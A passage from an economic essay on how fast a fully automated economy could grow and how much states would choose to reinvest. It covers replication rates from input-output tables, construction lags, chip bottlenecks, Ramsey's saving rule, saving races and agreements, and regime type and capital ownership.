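The last row corresponds to doubling times of about 18, 14 and 9 months. Binder expects an industry run by robots to fall between emergency and round-the-clock use. A state that ran its plants round the clock could consume 38 per cent of its net output and still grow as fast as one that saved everything but ran its plants at the emergency level.

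The product mix changes as much as the growth rate. Machinery rises from 1.1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Robot factories make up only 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent. A robot can pay for itself in six weeks while the economy takes a year to double, because most of what has to be copied is something other than robots.

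The least reliable of these figures is probably the one for computing, because the estimate of what it takes to match a brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. Binder has since written that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but the earlier tables do not support this. In them, a tenfold rise cuts r under emergency use from 0.79 to 0.46, before any allowance for lags or resources. The economy would still double in a year and a half. But a hundredfold rise in computing needs is also plausible, and that could seriously slow growth until somebody made the software more efficient.

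Similar calculations for 18 rich countries give results close to the American ones, after allowing for coarser data. If r is much the same everywhere, differences in saving matter, as the argument assumes. Binder found no reliable tables for China, the obvious gap, but expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

The calculations depend on machines taking over production. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone might not be enough for such a transformation. The tables can't show how likely full automation is. One reader, who recommended Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought the calculations showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave little indication of how likely it was.

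### Why delays matter so much

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction. At ordinary interest rates a two-year wait adds about 10 per cent to the cost of capital. In an economy that grows at 0.8 a year, the same materials could have multiplied almost fivefold in those two years.

The effect is easiest to see with a single good. Suppose that capital K yields rK a year, that all of it goes into new capital, and that each new unit starts work only after a lag of τ years. Capital then grows according to

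K'(t) = r K(t − τ)

Under steady growth at rate g, capital τ years ago was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ). So

g = r e^(−gτ), or equivalently g = ln(r/g) / τ

When the lag is short compared with the doubling time, e^(−gτ) is close to one and growth is close to r. When the lag is long, the second form is more informative: growth is roughly a logarithm divided by the lag. Because logarithms change slowly, making the machines far more productive then raises growth only slightly. The main limit on growth is the wait for new machines.

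| Rate without a lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

With a two-year lag, machines that are ten times as productive (8 instead of 0.8) raise growth by a factor of only 2.7.

If a state reinvests a share s of its output, its capital growth is s r K(t − τ). Lags therefore reduce the advantage of a higher s, just as they do for a higher r. With r = 0.8, the first two rows of the table can represent a state that reinvests half its output and one that reinvests all of it. With a one-year lag, the second state grows only 1.65 times as fast as the first, rather than twice as fast, and its lead after ten years of steady growth is about 7-fold instead of 55-fold. If its plants took two years to come into use, it would grow slightly more slowly than a state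 that reinvested half its output with no delays.

So how quickly a state can build matters a great deal. Most factories take one to two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats as current best practice, and robot crews working day and night might need three to six months. The effective lag is about half the construction time, because materials arrive throughout construction, with the last arriving just before the plant opens. The figures of 0.59 and 0.95 assume an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. This is fairly cautious, since it allows for a year of building. Permits and planning disputes would also add to the lag, and a government can shorten those without asking anyone to consume less.

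### Better methods, including old ones

Keeping the methods of 2017 is artificial, because firms chose them when workers were expensive and capital was cheap. Binder expects that an economy free to change its methods would grow considerably faster. The central estimate is an r of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, without new technology.

Part of the gain comes from removing inputs to today's mining and manufacturing that only people need, such as office blocks, lunches, payroll departments and driver's cabs. This raises r under emergency use to about 0.88. Bringing the average factory closer to the best in its industry adds a little more.

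Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. If an economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a machine that lasts thirty years, so nearly all of the machine's service comes after the economy has grown too large for it to matter much. A flimsier machine that costs less and is ready sooner is a better buy. Robots and computers would also do a worker's job for roughly 8 per cent of the present wage, so firms would use more labour and less equipment for each ton of steel. Together, all these changes bring r to between 1.3 and 1.4.

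Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with older American tables and found that the rate had more than halved since 1947. Labour-saving progress raised output per worker, but it also raised the amount of capital needed per unit of output, which lowers r. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and modest equipment could therefore copy itself faster than a modern one with five workers and much more machinery, if robots could do the fifty workers' jobs cheaply.

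Hamburger and colleagues had already let their model choose the best process for each good from the tables of 1919 to 1947, which raised the expansion factor to 3.09. The modern version chooses among methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 goods comparable across at least some of those years. With the offices removed as well, r reaches 1.12 if the choice covers only goods that can be measured in tons or kilowatt-hours, and between 1.7 and 1.8 with the full list and the other improvements.

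The upper half of the range from 1 to 2 is much less certain than the lower half. An AI model, Claude, supplied the limits on how much cheaper each type of equipment could get, and no measurements support them. The estimates of how readily firms swap capital for labour come from small changes in wages, but here they are applied to a fall of more than 90 per cent. Cars also changed between 1987 and 2017, so comparisons between those years are imprecise.

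The historical finding weakens the idea that the most advanced economy has the highest r. Once both could build robots, a poorer country whose factories use a lot of labour and little capital might copy them faster than a rich country could copy its own. It would not keep that advantage for long, because the rich country also knows the older methods and could adopt them.

### A second estimate, and whether growth speeds up

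Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar answer a year earlier in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They estimated how long the world's robots would take to double in number if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies.

There are two ways to estimate how long an industry would take to copy itself. The first starts from American manufacturing, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Round-the-clock operation and better management would shorten that to a year or less. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made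 it. Doubling the number of robots would mean doubling the factories too, and building those in weeks would be very expensive. Accounting for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it again to about one.

The agreement with Binder gives limited reassurance, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the first method and give less weight to the second. The first method also compares manufacturing only with its own capital, leaving out the mines and power stations that supply it. Binder's tables are better evidence because they include those.

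The number of robots can grow rapidly without robots copying themselves. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) describes a scenario in which the world's humanoid robots increase from about 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050, doubling every 18 months. In the paper's model, ordinary factories run by people achieve this growth. Robots become self-sustaining only if working robots build new ones faster than old ones go out of service, and nobody yet has data on that.

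Forethought goes further than Binder on what happens next. In many industries, costs fall by the same percentage each time total production doubles. If robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar think making robots twice as easy to build would take between one and five doublings of the robot population. For the American economy as a whole, the figure is about three. If it were also three for robots, growth that started at one doubling a year would mathematically become infinite in a little over four years.

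Within that range, either the thriftier state or the larger one can win. If the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of output, it is proportional to output raised to the power of one third. A full saver that starts at a tenth of a half saver's size overtakes it only if that power is below about 0.3, so here it narrowly loses. If the growth rate takes five doublings of output to double, the power is 0.2 and the full saver wins. If it takes only one, the half saver stays far ahead. This assumes that each state learns only from its own factories.

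Davidson and Hadshar suggest, as an upper limit, that robots might eventually double in days or weeks, pointing out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But animals multiply quickly because they are small and need no buildings. As long as industry has to put up buildings, the lag equation applies. With a three-month lag, even an r of 8 gives a growth rate of only 3.4 a year, or a doubling every ten weeks. To approach Davidson and Hadshar's limit, learning would have to shorten construction as well as cut costs.

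### Where thrift stops helping

All these rates assume an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of output, and no country does. The United States in 2017 produced many meals and haircuts but very few machine tools. It would have to shift to that mix before it could grow at r, and this shift is the first point at which extra saving stops having an effect.

A simple case shows what outside money can do. Suppose investors divert a fraction f of national output Y each year into a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Its capital after t years is

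K = (fY/r) × (e^(rt) − 1)

The contribution from outside, f, only multiplies the result, while r is in the exponent. In Binder's calculation, total output doubles after about five years if f is 13 per cent, roughly what America now invests in physical capital. If f is 0.1 per cent, which is 130 times smaller, output doubles only about seven years later. How much the new sector reinvests of its own output matters more, and that reinvestment doesn't reduce what people consume today.

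Binder has also modelled the transition in more detail, using the 2017 tables reduced to 71 sectors. In the model, a planner decides where to invest at each moment but may not let households' consumption of anything fall below its present level. The best measure of overall progress is the output of electricity and other utilities, because every industry needs energy and power stations require a lot of capital. Machinery and metals double within months because there is so little of them to begin with, but energy takes longer.

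The table gives the years until energy output doubles and quadruples, with plants in emergency use. The share invested includes replacing worn-out capital, so it is somewhat higher than s.

| Share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 3.8 / 6.6 | 5.3 / 8.5 | 6.7 / over 10 |
| 50 per cent | 2.6 / 4.5 | 4.3 / 6.6 | 5.8 / 8.4 |
| 70 per cent or more | 2.4 / 3.8–3.9 | 4.1 / 6.0 | 5.6–5.7 / 7.8–7.9 |

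Raising the saving rate above about 70 per cent barely speeds up the first doubling. The sectors that make capital goods are a small part of the economy, and equipment from other sectors, such as restaurant kitchens, can't be converted to make turbines. Until the capital goods sectors have grown, there is nothing for the extra savings to buy. Even raising the rate from 50 to 70 per cent brings the first doubling forward by only about two months, while moving from normal operation to emergency use brings it forward by almost two years (from 4.3 to 2.4 years, with no lag).

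Dismantling the existing economy for parts wouldn't speed up growth much either. America has about $50 trillion worth of buildings and equipment, but people are using most of it, and much of the rest is housing and shops. Even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of its value, the first doubling would come only a few months sooner.

Saving more speeds growth more once the machine-building sectors are in place. With a half-year lag, the second doubling takes 1.9 years at the highest saving rates, 2.3 years at 50 per cent and 3.2 years at 30 per cent. So if a state cuts consumption sharply from the first day, its people live with less for several years before it gains much on a rival that saves moderately, and the rival has that time to notice and raise its own saving. A state that already has a large machinery and metals industry when automation arrives might gain more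 from that industry than from any later cut in consumption.

The model starts with a mature automated economy in which investors respond at once. It leaves out the time needed to fix early mistakes in the first robot factories. On the other hand, it starts from the industry of 2017, whereas firms would probably have begun to shift towards robots and machinery before the last tasks were automated.

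### Are chips the bottleneck?

A shortage within one sector can go unnoticed in a model with 71 sectors, or even 398. Several people who read Binder's estimates thought advanced computer chips were the most likely example. Chip plants are among the most complex factories in the world, and there are long waits for their specialised equipment. If every robot needs chips, industry can't keep doubling every year unless chip production does too. One critic thought the shortage might appear only after several doublings, but still considered it a plausible main limit on growth.

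Binder replied that chips are a small fraction of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long waits. Binder also acknowledged not having studied the question in detail and said the problem might be hidden inside a broader sector.

An input that makes up a small share of capital can still limit growth. In the two-good economy, energy accounts for 20 of the 170 that goes into production each year, but too little of it would stop the machine works. If chip output could double only every two years while everything else grew at 0.59 a year, the number of chips per unit of industry would halve about every three years. Whether that slowed growth would depend on how well robots could run on fewer or simpler chips.

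There are reasons to think they could, at least for a while. The computing power needed for a given task has been falling quickly. Many industrial machines could use older types of chip, which are much easier to make in quantity than those that need extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits. The critics' case is strongest for the early years, when almost all the computing has to come from existing plants and the machines that equip new ones are scarce. Even a state that saved its entire output in those years could have to wait for chips.

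## How much a state would choose to consume

When a state can turn extra saving into extra growth, how much it chooses to save depends on what the saving is for. A government that wants its people to live well will consume some of its output rather than reinvest it all, while one that mainly wants to be larger than its neighbour may have no obvious limit on how much to reinvest.

### The golden rule

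In Solow's model, one saving rate gives people the highest consumption they can sustain. Economists call this the golden rule, after a 1961 paper by Edmund Phelps. If a country saves too little, its workers have few machines and produce little. If it saves too much, they have plenty of machines, but most of their output goes to equipping new workers.

The table uses the version of the model described earlier, with a capital share of one third. It sets output and consumption per unit of effective labour at the golden rule to 100.

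| Saving rate | Steady output | Steady consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 74 |
| 20% | 77 | 93 |
| 33% (golden rule) | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 122 | 92 |
| 70% | 145 | 65 |
| 90% | 164 | 25 |

An extra machine raises output each year by the return on capital. But if effective labour grows by 2 per cent a year, the country must add 2 per cent to that machine each year to keep equipment per unit of effective labour constant. As long as the return is above 2 per cent, the machine yields more than this added investment uses. At the golden rule, the return equals the growth rate. Beyond that point, people could consume more both now and later by saving less, so even a very patient government has no reason to accumulate more capital for the sake of consumption. It might still do so to raise output, which keeps rising all the way down the table.

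Gaillard, Morrison and Wangner (2026), in *The Savings Wedge*, estimate that by the golden rule the United States under-saved by 10 per cent before 2005 and has since over-saved by 6 per cent. They argue that the rule leaves out two benefits of saving, which arise because more capital raises wages and lowers the return on capital. This helps poorer households, who live mainly on wages, and makes household incomes safer, because wages are less risky than income from capital. Including both benefits, they find under-saving of 30 per cent before 2005 and no over-saving afterwards. Neither benefit would exist in a fully automated AK economy, where more capital neither raises wages nor lowers the return on capital.

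The golden rule also stops being useful when industry can copy itself. The return on capital stays at r however much capital there is, and the economy grows at s × r, where s is the saving rate. The return therefore exceeds the growth rate at any saving rate below 100 per cent, so by this test no state ever saves too much, even one that saves everything for ever and never consumes anything.

Consumption after t years is

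C = (1 − s) × Y₀ × e^(srt)

Suppose r is 0.8 and two states start with the same output. One saves 90 per cent and the other 50 per cent. People in the first state start out consuming a fifth as much as people in the second. Their consumption catches up after five years, and after 6.7 years they have consumed more in total. By year ten they consume almost five times as much. An impatient electorate might therefore accept five years of lower consumption if it believed the forecast.

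By the same reasoning, saving 99 per cent is better than saving 90, though this time the state that saves more needs 32 years to catch up in consumption. A state saving 99.9 per cent needs 320 years to catch up with one saving 99. For any saving rate, some higher rate eventually allows more consumption, but the wait gets longer with each increase. A government choosing a rate therefore has to decide how much the wait matters.

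### Ramsey's rule

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1928 how a planner should make this choice. The modern version uses two numbers, the discount rate, δ, and the elasticity of marginal utility, θ. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the planner marks down future wellbeing. The elasticity describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. An extra loaf of bread is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if θ is 1, and a quarter as much if θ is 2.

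Suppose the planner cuts consumption today by one loaf's worth and invests that amount for a short time h. Its value changes in three ways.

- The investment grows by a factor of e^(rh).
- The planner marks the result down by e^(−δh), because it comes later.
- People are richer by then. If consumption grows at rate g, each loaf is worth less to them by a factor of e^(−θgh).

If the product of the three is above one, the planner should invest more, and if it is below one, less. At the best plan it equals one, so r − δ − θg = 0, or

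g = (r − δ) / θ

In an AK economy growth is also s × r, so the saving rate is

s = (1 − δ/r) / θ

When the discount rate is very small compared with r, the share saved is close to 1/θ. The planner saves nearly 100 per cent if θ is 1, 74 per cent if it is 1.35, and 50 per cent if it is 2. (If θ is 1 and the discount rate is exactly zero, there is no best plan, because the planner would put off consumption for ever.) Faster copying hardly changes these figures. A higher r raises the return on saving, but it also makes the people who will benefit richer, so they need the extra consumption less.

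*The AI Industrial Explosion* cites estimates of θ that mostly lie between 1 and 2. It also cites a survey of more than 200 economists by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, in which the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. All this evidence comes from people whose consumption changes by modest amounts. The saving rate depends heavily on how much people value additional consumption after their income rises a hundredfold, which nobody has measured.

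The next table gives the saving rate for an economy with an r of 0.59, Binder's estimate for plants in emergency use after allowing for lags.

| Discount rate | θ = 1 | θ = 1.35 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| 2% | 97% | 72% | 64% | 48% |
| 10% | 83% | 62% | 55% | 42% |
| 30% | 49% | 36% | 33% | 25% |

In Binder's illustration, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year under emergency use, which gives a doubling time of 2.2 years. If plants never stop, it falls from 0.95 to 0.57, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years. These figures match a θ of about 1.5 and a discount rate of about 10 per cent, so the planner saves 55 to 60 per cent of net output.

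Patience turns out to matter less than one might expect. Take two states with an r of 0.59 and a θ of 1.5, one with a discount rate of 2 per cent and the other with 10 per cent. Most governments would consider that a large difference. The first state grows at 0.38 a year and the second at 0.327, so it takes 13 years for the first to become twice as large. By then both have grown at least 70-fold. (If investors can move capital across borders, the most patient owner may end up with nearly all of it, but that takes even longer.)

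Differences in θ matter much more. If both states discount at 2 per cent, but one has a θ of 1 and the other a θ of 2, the first is twice as large after 2.4 years. In a planner's calculation, θ measures how much it matters that people today are poorer than their successors. A government that doesn't mind this inequality will save far more than one that does, even if both discount the future at the same rate.

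### Risk as a reason to consume now

A discount rate of 10 per cent would be very high for a government planning a railway. Binder considers high rates because rapid AI-driven growth might be dangerous. If war, political collapse or human extinction could wipe out the future, people have less reason to save for it.

A constant yearly risk that everything ends works exactly like a discount rate. If the risk is 10 per cent a year, consumption planned for ten years from now has only a 37 per cent chance of happening, and the planner should weight it by that probability. With θ at 1.5, a planner who is otherwise perfectly patient would then save 55 per cent instead of 67. At a rate of 30 per cent a year, which means about a one in four chance of disaster every year, the saving rate falls to 33 per cent, but industry would still double every three and a half years.

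Not every danger has this effect. The risk of a disaster that would leave people alive but poor is a reason to save, because they would value their savings more afterward. The effect of a risk of conquest is less clear. It lowers the value of factories that an enemy might capture, but a state may also think that more factories would make conquest less likely.

A ruler who cares only about what happens while in office would treat the risk of losing power like the risk of a catastrophe. In an ordinary economy with a 5 per cent return on capital, such a ruler with a 10 per cent yearly chance of being overthrown wouldn't invest at all and would run down the country's capital. With an r of 0.59, at which factories pay for themselves in under two years, the same ruler would reinvest more than half of output.

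### Saving as a race

Ramsey's planner has no rivals, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that firms compete for market share, countries for power and individuals for position. A state that cares about its rank therefore has a reason to save besides providing for its people's future consumption.

A small invented game shows the effect. Each of two equal states scores its saving rate s by

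ln(1 − s) + 2s + 3 × (s − rival's s)

The first term is the loss from consuming less now, the second is the value of being richer later, and the third is the value of growing faster than the rival. Each state would save 50 per cent without the third term, but with it the best choice is to save 80 per cent, whatever the rival does. The table gives a state's own score.

| | Rival saves 50% | Rival saves 80% |
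|---|---|---|
| State saves 50% | 0.31 | −0.59 |
| State saves 80% | 0.89 | −0.01 |

Both states save 80 per cent and score −0.01. Neither gains rank, and both would have been better off if each had saved 50 per cent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and arms races often have the same structure.

A race between two states to out-save each other wastes less than an arms race, because factories can be switched to supplying houses and hospitals if the race stops, while tanks remain tanks. If r is 0.8, a state that saves 80 per cent will be consuming more than one that saves 50 per cent in less than four years. The loss is serious only if the race never ends or ends in a war.

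Some states might give up more than consumption for rank. Davidson's essay for Forethought considers a leading country that blocks exports of its technology, which lowers its own output but raises its future share of world output. In one illustration, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output by two-thirds. An economy growing at 0.59 a year would need almost two years to recover, while one that doubled every week would need eleven days. Davidson thinks a few weeks of slower growth might seem a small sacrifice for dominance.

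### Could states agree to hold back?

Binder argues that restraint would be unstable. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move next door. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the necessary robots and AI systems. The temptation would never fade, since any country that gave in would be far richer within a few years, and Binder concludes that someone would give in.

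This argument is strong against a ban on automated industry, but weaker against an agreement in which everyone automates and saves at most, say, half of output. Suppose an outsider starts at a hundredth of the signatories' size and saves 80 per cent with an r of 0.8. If the signatories have banned automation and barely grow, the outsider catches up in about seven years. If they have automated and save 50 per cent, it takes 19 years. An agreement to cap saving could therefore begin with a few large economies and deal with the smaller ones later.

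A large signatory that cheated would also gain an advantage slowly. If it secretly saved 80 per cent instead of 50, it would be 27 per cent larger than the others after a year and about twice as large after three. The others could reverse a 27 per cent lead by saving more for a while, so the agreement could survive if they caught cheating within a year or so.

Inspectors would have trouble measuring a saving rate, however. A government can count a car plant as a consumer industry and later use it to make robots, and a tunnel can serve commuters or a mine. A limit on physical size, such as total electricity generation, would be easier to check because power stations are hard to hide. The agreement would also need a penalty that the other states were willing to impose, and the obvious one is to restart the race.

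Fear of precedent might help hold such an agreement together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. Fifty-one of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody. Davidson doubts the fear would be enough, because a bloc could be united by an ideology, and a single country's government can stop its regions from breaking away. The second reason seems stronger in a contest between two large states, since neither needs a coalition.

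### Can autocracies consume less for longer?

The usual reason for expecting an authoritarian state to save more than a democracy is that voters punish a government that cuts their consumption to invest more, even if they would be better off later, while a dictator can ignore the public.

In *Regimes and Industrialization*, Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020) review earlier studies and report that autocracies save more on average and that their growth relies more on physical investment, though these results are "not entirely robust". Their own study covers most countries over two centuries and measures industrialisation by railway freight, energy use, iron and steel production, and manufacturing output. After allowing for fixed differences between countries, they conclude that industrialisation is one of the few areas in which autocracies may have a significant advantage.

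They give three reasons for it. Autocrats depend on small groups of supporters, and industrial policy is a good way to reward such groups. Autocrats also have more to fear from losing a war, so they want the industry that supplies an army. Finally, autocrats can use force against people who stand in the way of a new dam or steelworks.

A state's ability to use force may matter more than its ability to hold down consumption. Gerring and colleagues note that seizing land is quicker and cheaper than buying it from thousands of small owners and fighting the lawsuits. If r is 0.8, cutting the delay before new plants start work from a year to six months raises the growth rate from 0.49 to 0.59. A state that kept the one-year delay couldn't match that even by saving everything. A democracy could gain as much by granting planning permission faster.

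Other evidence favours democracies. *Researchers find vast gains in productivity after countries democratize* (Dizikes, 2019) reports a study co-written by the economist Daron Acemoglu. The study found that countries that become democratic have about 20 per cent higher output after 25 years than they would have had under authoritarian rule. That is a large gain in an ordinary economy, but it amounts to only 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. At an r of 0.8, a difference of one percentage point in the saving rate would change growth by more than that. The study shows that democracy is good for growth in economies that depend on people, but it provides little evidence about economies that don't.

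The average autocracy may also be misleading, because growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies, a pattern economists call the "autocratic gamble". One explanation is that some dictators care about their people's long-term welfare and others just steal. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) tests this with data for more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019. It combines indicators of health, education, public goods and careful decision-making into a single measure of "long-term benevolence". If some autocrats were unusually benevolent, a few autocracies should have stood out on this measure as they do on growth.

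Democracies scored higher in every decade, by at least 0.85 of a standard deviation, and a larger share of democracies than of autocracies exceeded any given score. Millemaci and colleagues conclude that fast growth under autocracy probably comes from the regime's self-interest, but they acknowledge that their statistical methods cannot fully rule out other differences between the countries.

The argument about reinvestment doesn't depend on a dictator being wise. A ruler who wants steel for the sake of power will reinvest just as much as one who wants it for the people's grandchildren, and perhaps more. The Soviet Union showed how much suffering such a ruler can impose. In a race, the fastest state also matters more than the average one, so if autocracies vary more, the highest saver is more likely to be an autocracy. But only a few states may be able to race at all, and the historical spread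 among a hundred governments is a poor guide to what two or three particular ones would do.

A ruler's time horizon may also matter. Millemaci and colleagues cite evidence that growth is faster under hereditary rulers, but only where their power has few constraints, and that growth worsens as autocrats age. As in the example of the insecure dictator, these differences would probably shrink if r were ten times today's returns.

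Full automation could also change regimes. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil can often ignore their people, and "full automation could make every state a petrostate". A democracy that automated could then lose the popular pressure that kept its consumption high. Voters who foresaw this would have a reason to secure a share of the machines' output while they still had influence.

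### The cost of a fixed living standard

A state can hold down consumption by making its people poorer, or by keeping them as well off as they are now while the economy grows. The second option slows growth much less than the formula s × r implies, because a fixed amount of consumption takes up a shrinking share of a growing economy.

Suppose a state starts with a net output of 1 and consumes 0.8 of it. It keeps consumption at 0.8 for good and reinvests the rest. Its output then grows by r × (Y − 0.8) a year, which gives

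Y = 0.8 + 0.2 × e^(rt)

With r at 0.8, consumption's share of output falls from 80 per cent to 45 per cent after two years, 7 per cent after five, and about 0.1 per cent after ten. The saving rate rises on its own towards 100 per cent, without anyone having to live on less than they did at the start.

A state that consumed nothing from the first day would eventually be five times as large as one that kept everyone at their present standard of living. The ratio would level off at five, whereas the lead over a state that saves half its output grows without limit. A fivefold lead is two years of growth, so in this simplified economy a dictator who starved the whole population for ten years would be only two years ahead of the other government.

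Living standards can even rise. If consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, far faster than in any rich country today, the state ends up about three years behind one that consumes nothing. But if consumption grows by 16 per cent a year, it stays at 80 per cent of output, so the saving rate never rises. So a modest difference in what people demand in the first years has a large effect later.

People might want much more than this. Binder estimates that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take over ten times today's physical output, before counting new goods such as custom-built mansions. Suppose a state saves half its output until its people consume ten times as much as at the start, then holds consumption at that level. Reaching that level takes a little under six years. The state ends up a twentieth of the size of one that never consumed anything,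 or 3.7 years behind it.

So a democracy could probably match an autocracy's growth rate within a few years if its people eventually have all they want, or at least let their consumption grow more slowly than the economy. If they insist on consuming a fixed share of what the machines make, as the half saver's people do, the gap keeps widening. It is hard to say which is more realistic. In rich countries consumption has so far risen roughly in line with income, but no country has kept its income growing by half every year for a decade. Even a temporary delay of two to four years could be dangerous, because it would put the rival five to twenty times ahead.

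### Does production need consumers?

An economy that reinvests 90 per cent of its output seems absurd to many people. Firms produce things to sell them, and if hardly anyone is buying cars or dinners, it isn't obvious why anyone would build another steelworks.

More than a century ago, Marxist economists argued over whether capitalism could keep growing without more consumption. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, held that it could do so indefinitely, as long as its industries grew in the right proportions. He imagined an economy in which machines had replaced every worker but one, who used all the machinery to make more machines. Rosa Luxemburg rejected this in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913). She thought making machines only to make more machines was senseless, and that capitalists had to find buyers outside the capitalist system, among peasants and in the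 colonies.

Von Neumann's model can settle part of the dispute. In the earlier example with two goods, nobody consumes anything, and the economy ends its first year with 45 machines and 30 units of energy. To expand by 50% again the next year, the owners need all of this output, so they buy it from one another, and every owner makes a profit. Tugan-Baranovsky was right that an economy can grow in this way without consumers.

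The example depends on every owner expecting the others to keep expanding. Suppose a country's output is 100, of which people consume 80 and investors buy 20. If investors lose confidence and halve their orders while consumption stays the same, sales fall by 10. If people consume 10 and investors buy 90, the same loss of confidence cuts sales by 45. A high-saving market economy could therefore have very deep slumps. A government that orders the factories itself doesn't depend on investors' confidence, though it may order the wrong ones.

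Luxemburg's other point, about motive, was stronger. Private investors usually build a factory because they expect somebody to want what it eventually leads to. Ramsey's planner also saves so that people can consume more later. If nobody intended to consume the output, an ordinary investor would have no reason to begin.

Rivalry between states can be a different reason to keep reinvesting. A government that wants to outgrow its neighbour has a use for another steelworks even if its citizens already have all the steel they want. Luxemburg ended her book with a chapter on military orders as an outlet for capital. But arms are a poor outlet for a state that wants to keep growing, because every tank it buys uses steel that could have gone into a factory.

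## Who owns the growth when capital can cross borders

In the race between the full saver and the half saver, each state built all its factories at home. If a state can also build or lend abroad, its saving rate still determines how much its residents own, but not how much industry is on its territory.

### Location and ownership

In national accounts, gross domestic product counts what a country produces inside its borders, whoever owns the factories, while gross national income counts what its residents earn, including income from factories they own abroad.

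Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, each have factories worth 100 that yield a net 80 a year. Northland's residents own all of Northland's factories and half of Southland's.

| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Factories inside the border | 100 | 100 |
| Factories its residents own | 150 | 50 |
| Net output produced there | 80 | 80 |
| Income of its residents | 120 | 40 |

The two countries produce the same amount, but Northland's residents earn three times as much. If people in both countries save half their income, Northlanders add factories worth 60 a year and Southlanders add factories worth 20.

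Over a longer period the two measures can give opposite rankings. Suppose the full saver and the half saver again start with an output of 1 each and r = 0.8, but the full saver puts half of its new factories in the half saver's territory. An owner's wealth grows at s × r wherever the factories are, so after ten years the full saver still owns 98 per cent of the total. But the half saver's territory now produces more than the full saver's, about 1,545 compared with 1,491, although its own people own just 3.5 per cent of the industry there.

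### Ramsey's two classes

If everyone can invest in the same factories, an owner's share of them depends on how much that owner saves. Ramsey's 1928 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, which contains his rule for a planner, ends with a conjecture about families who differ in patience.

Ramsey supposed that families live for ever, that each has its own constant discount rate, and that the amount of labour is fixed, so that more capital means a lower rate of interest. Families whose discount rate is below the rate of interest keep saving, while those with a higher discount rate spend their capital and then borrow for as long as anyone will lend. Society ends up in two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant the highest wellbeing anyone could conceive of, and he assumed that a finite income would buy it. Families stop accumulating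 once they reach bliss, so the thrifty class can include many of them.

Economists usually use "the Ramsey conjecture" to mean a harsher version, in which there is no bliss and only the most patient household ends up with capital. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) proved this version for an economy with diminishing returns.

Suppose three households have discount rates of 3, 4 and 5 per cent, and capital at first returns 6 per cent. All three save, and the return falls as capital accumulates. Once it drops below 5 per cent, the least patient household starts to spend its capital, and below 4 per cent the next one does too. The return settles at 3 per cent, by which point the most patient household owns all the capital and the other two live on their wages.

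The proof requires that each household's patience never change. It also requires that nobody can borrow against future wages, since otherwise the impatient households would go into debt until interest took nearly all their pay. Finally, it requires that there be no shocks, because a household that might lose its job has a reason to hold some savings even if it is impatient.

Relaxing the conditions can let other households keep some capital. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) models people who die and leave their wealth to descendants whose patience is random. Patient people are richer on average, but they never own everything. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin) models new households that keep arriving with nothing. Depending on the circumstances, either the most patient still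 own all the capital or others hold some too.

Becker's mechanism also needs the return on capital to fall, but in an AK economy it stays at r. Hayashi notes that when the interest rate is constant, households generally divide into those whose wealth shrinks towards nothing and those whose wealth grows without limit. If r is 0.59, only households with a discount rate above 59 per cent would see their wealth shrink, so nearly everyone who starts with some capital gets richer.

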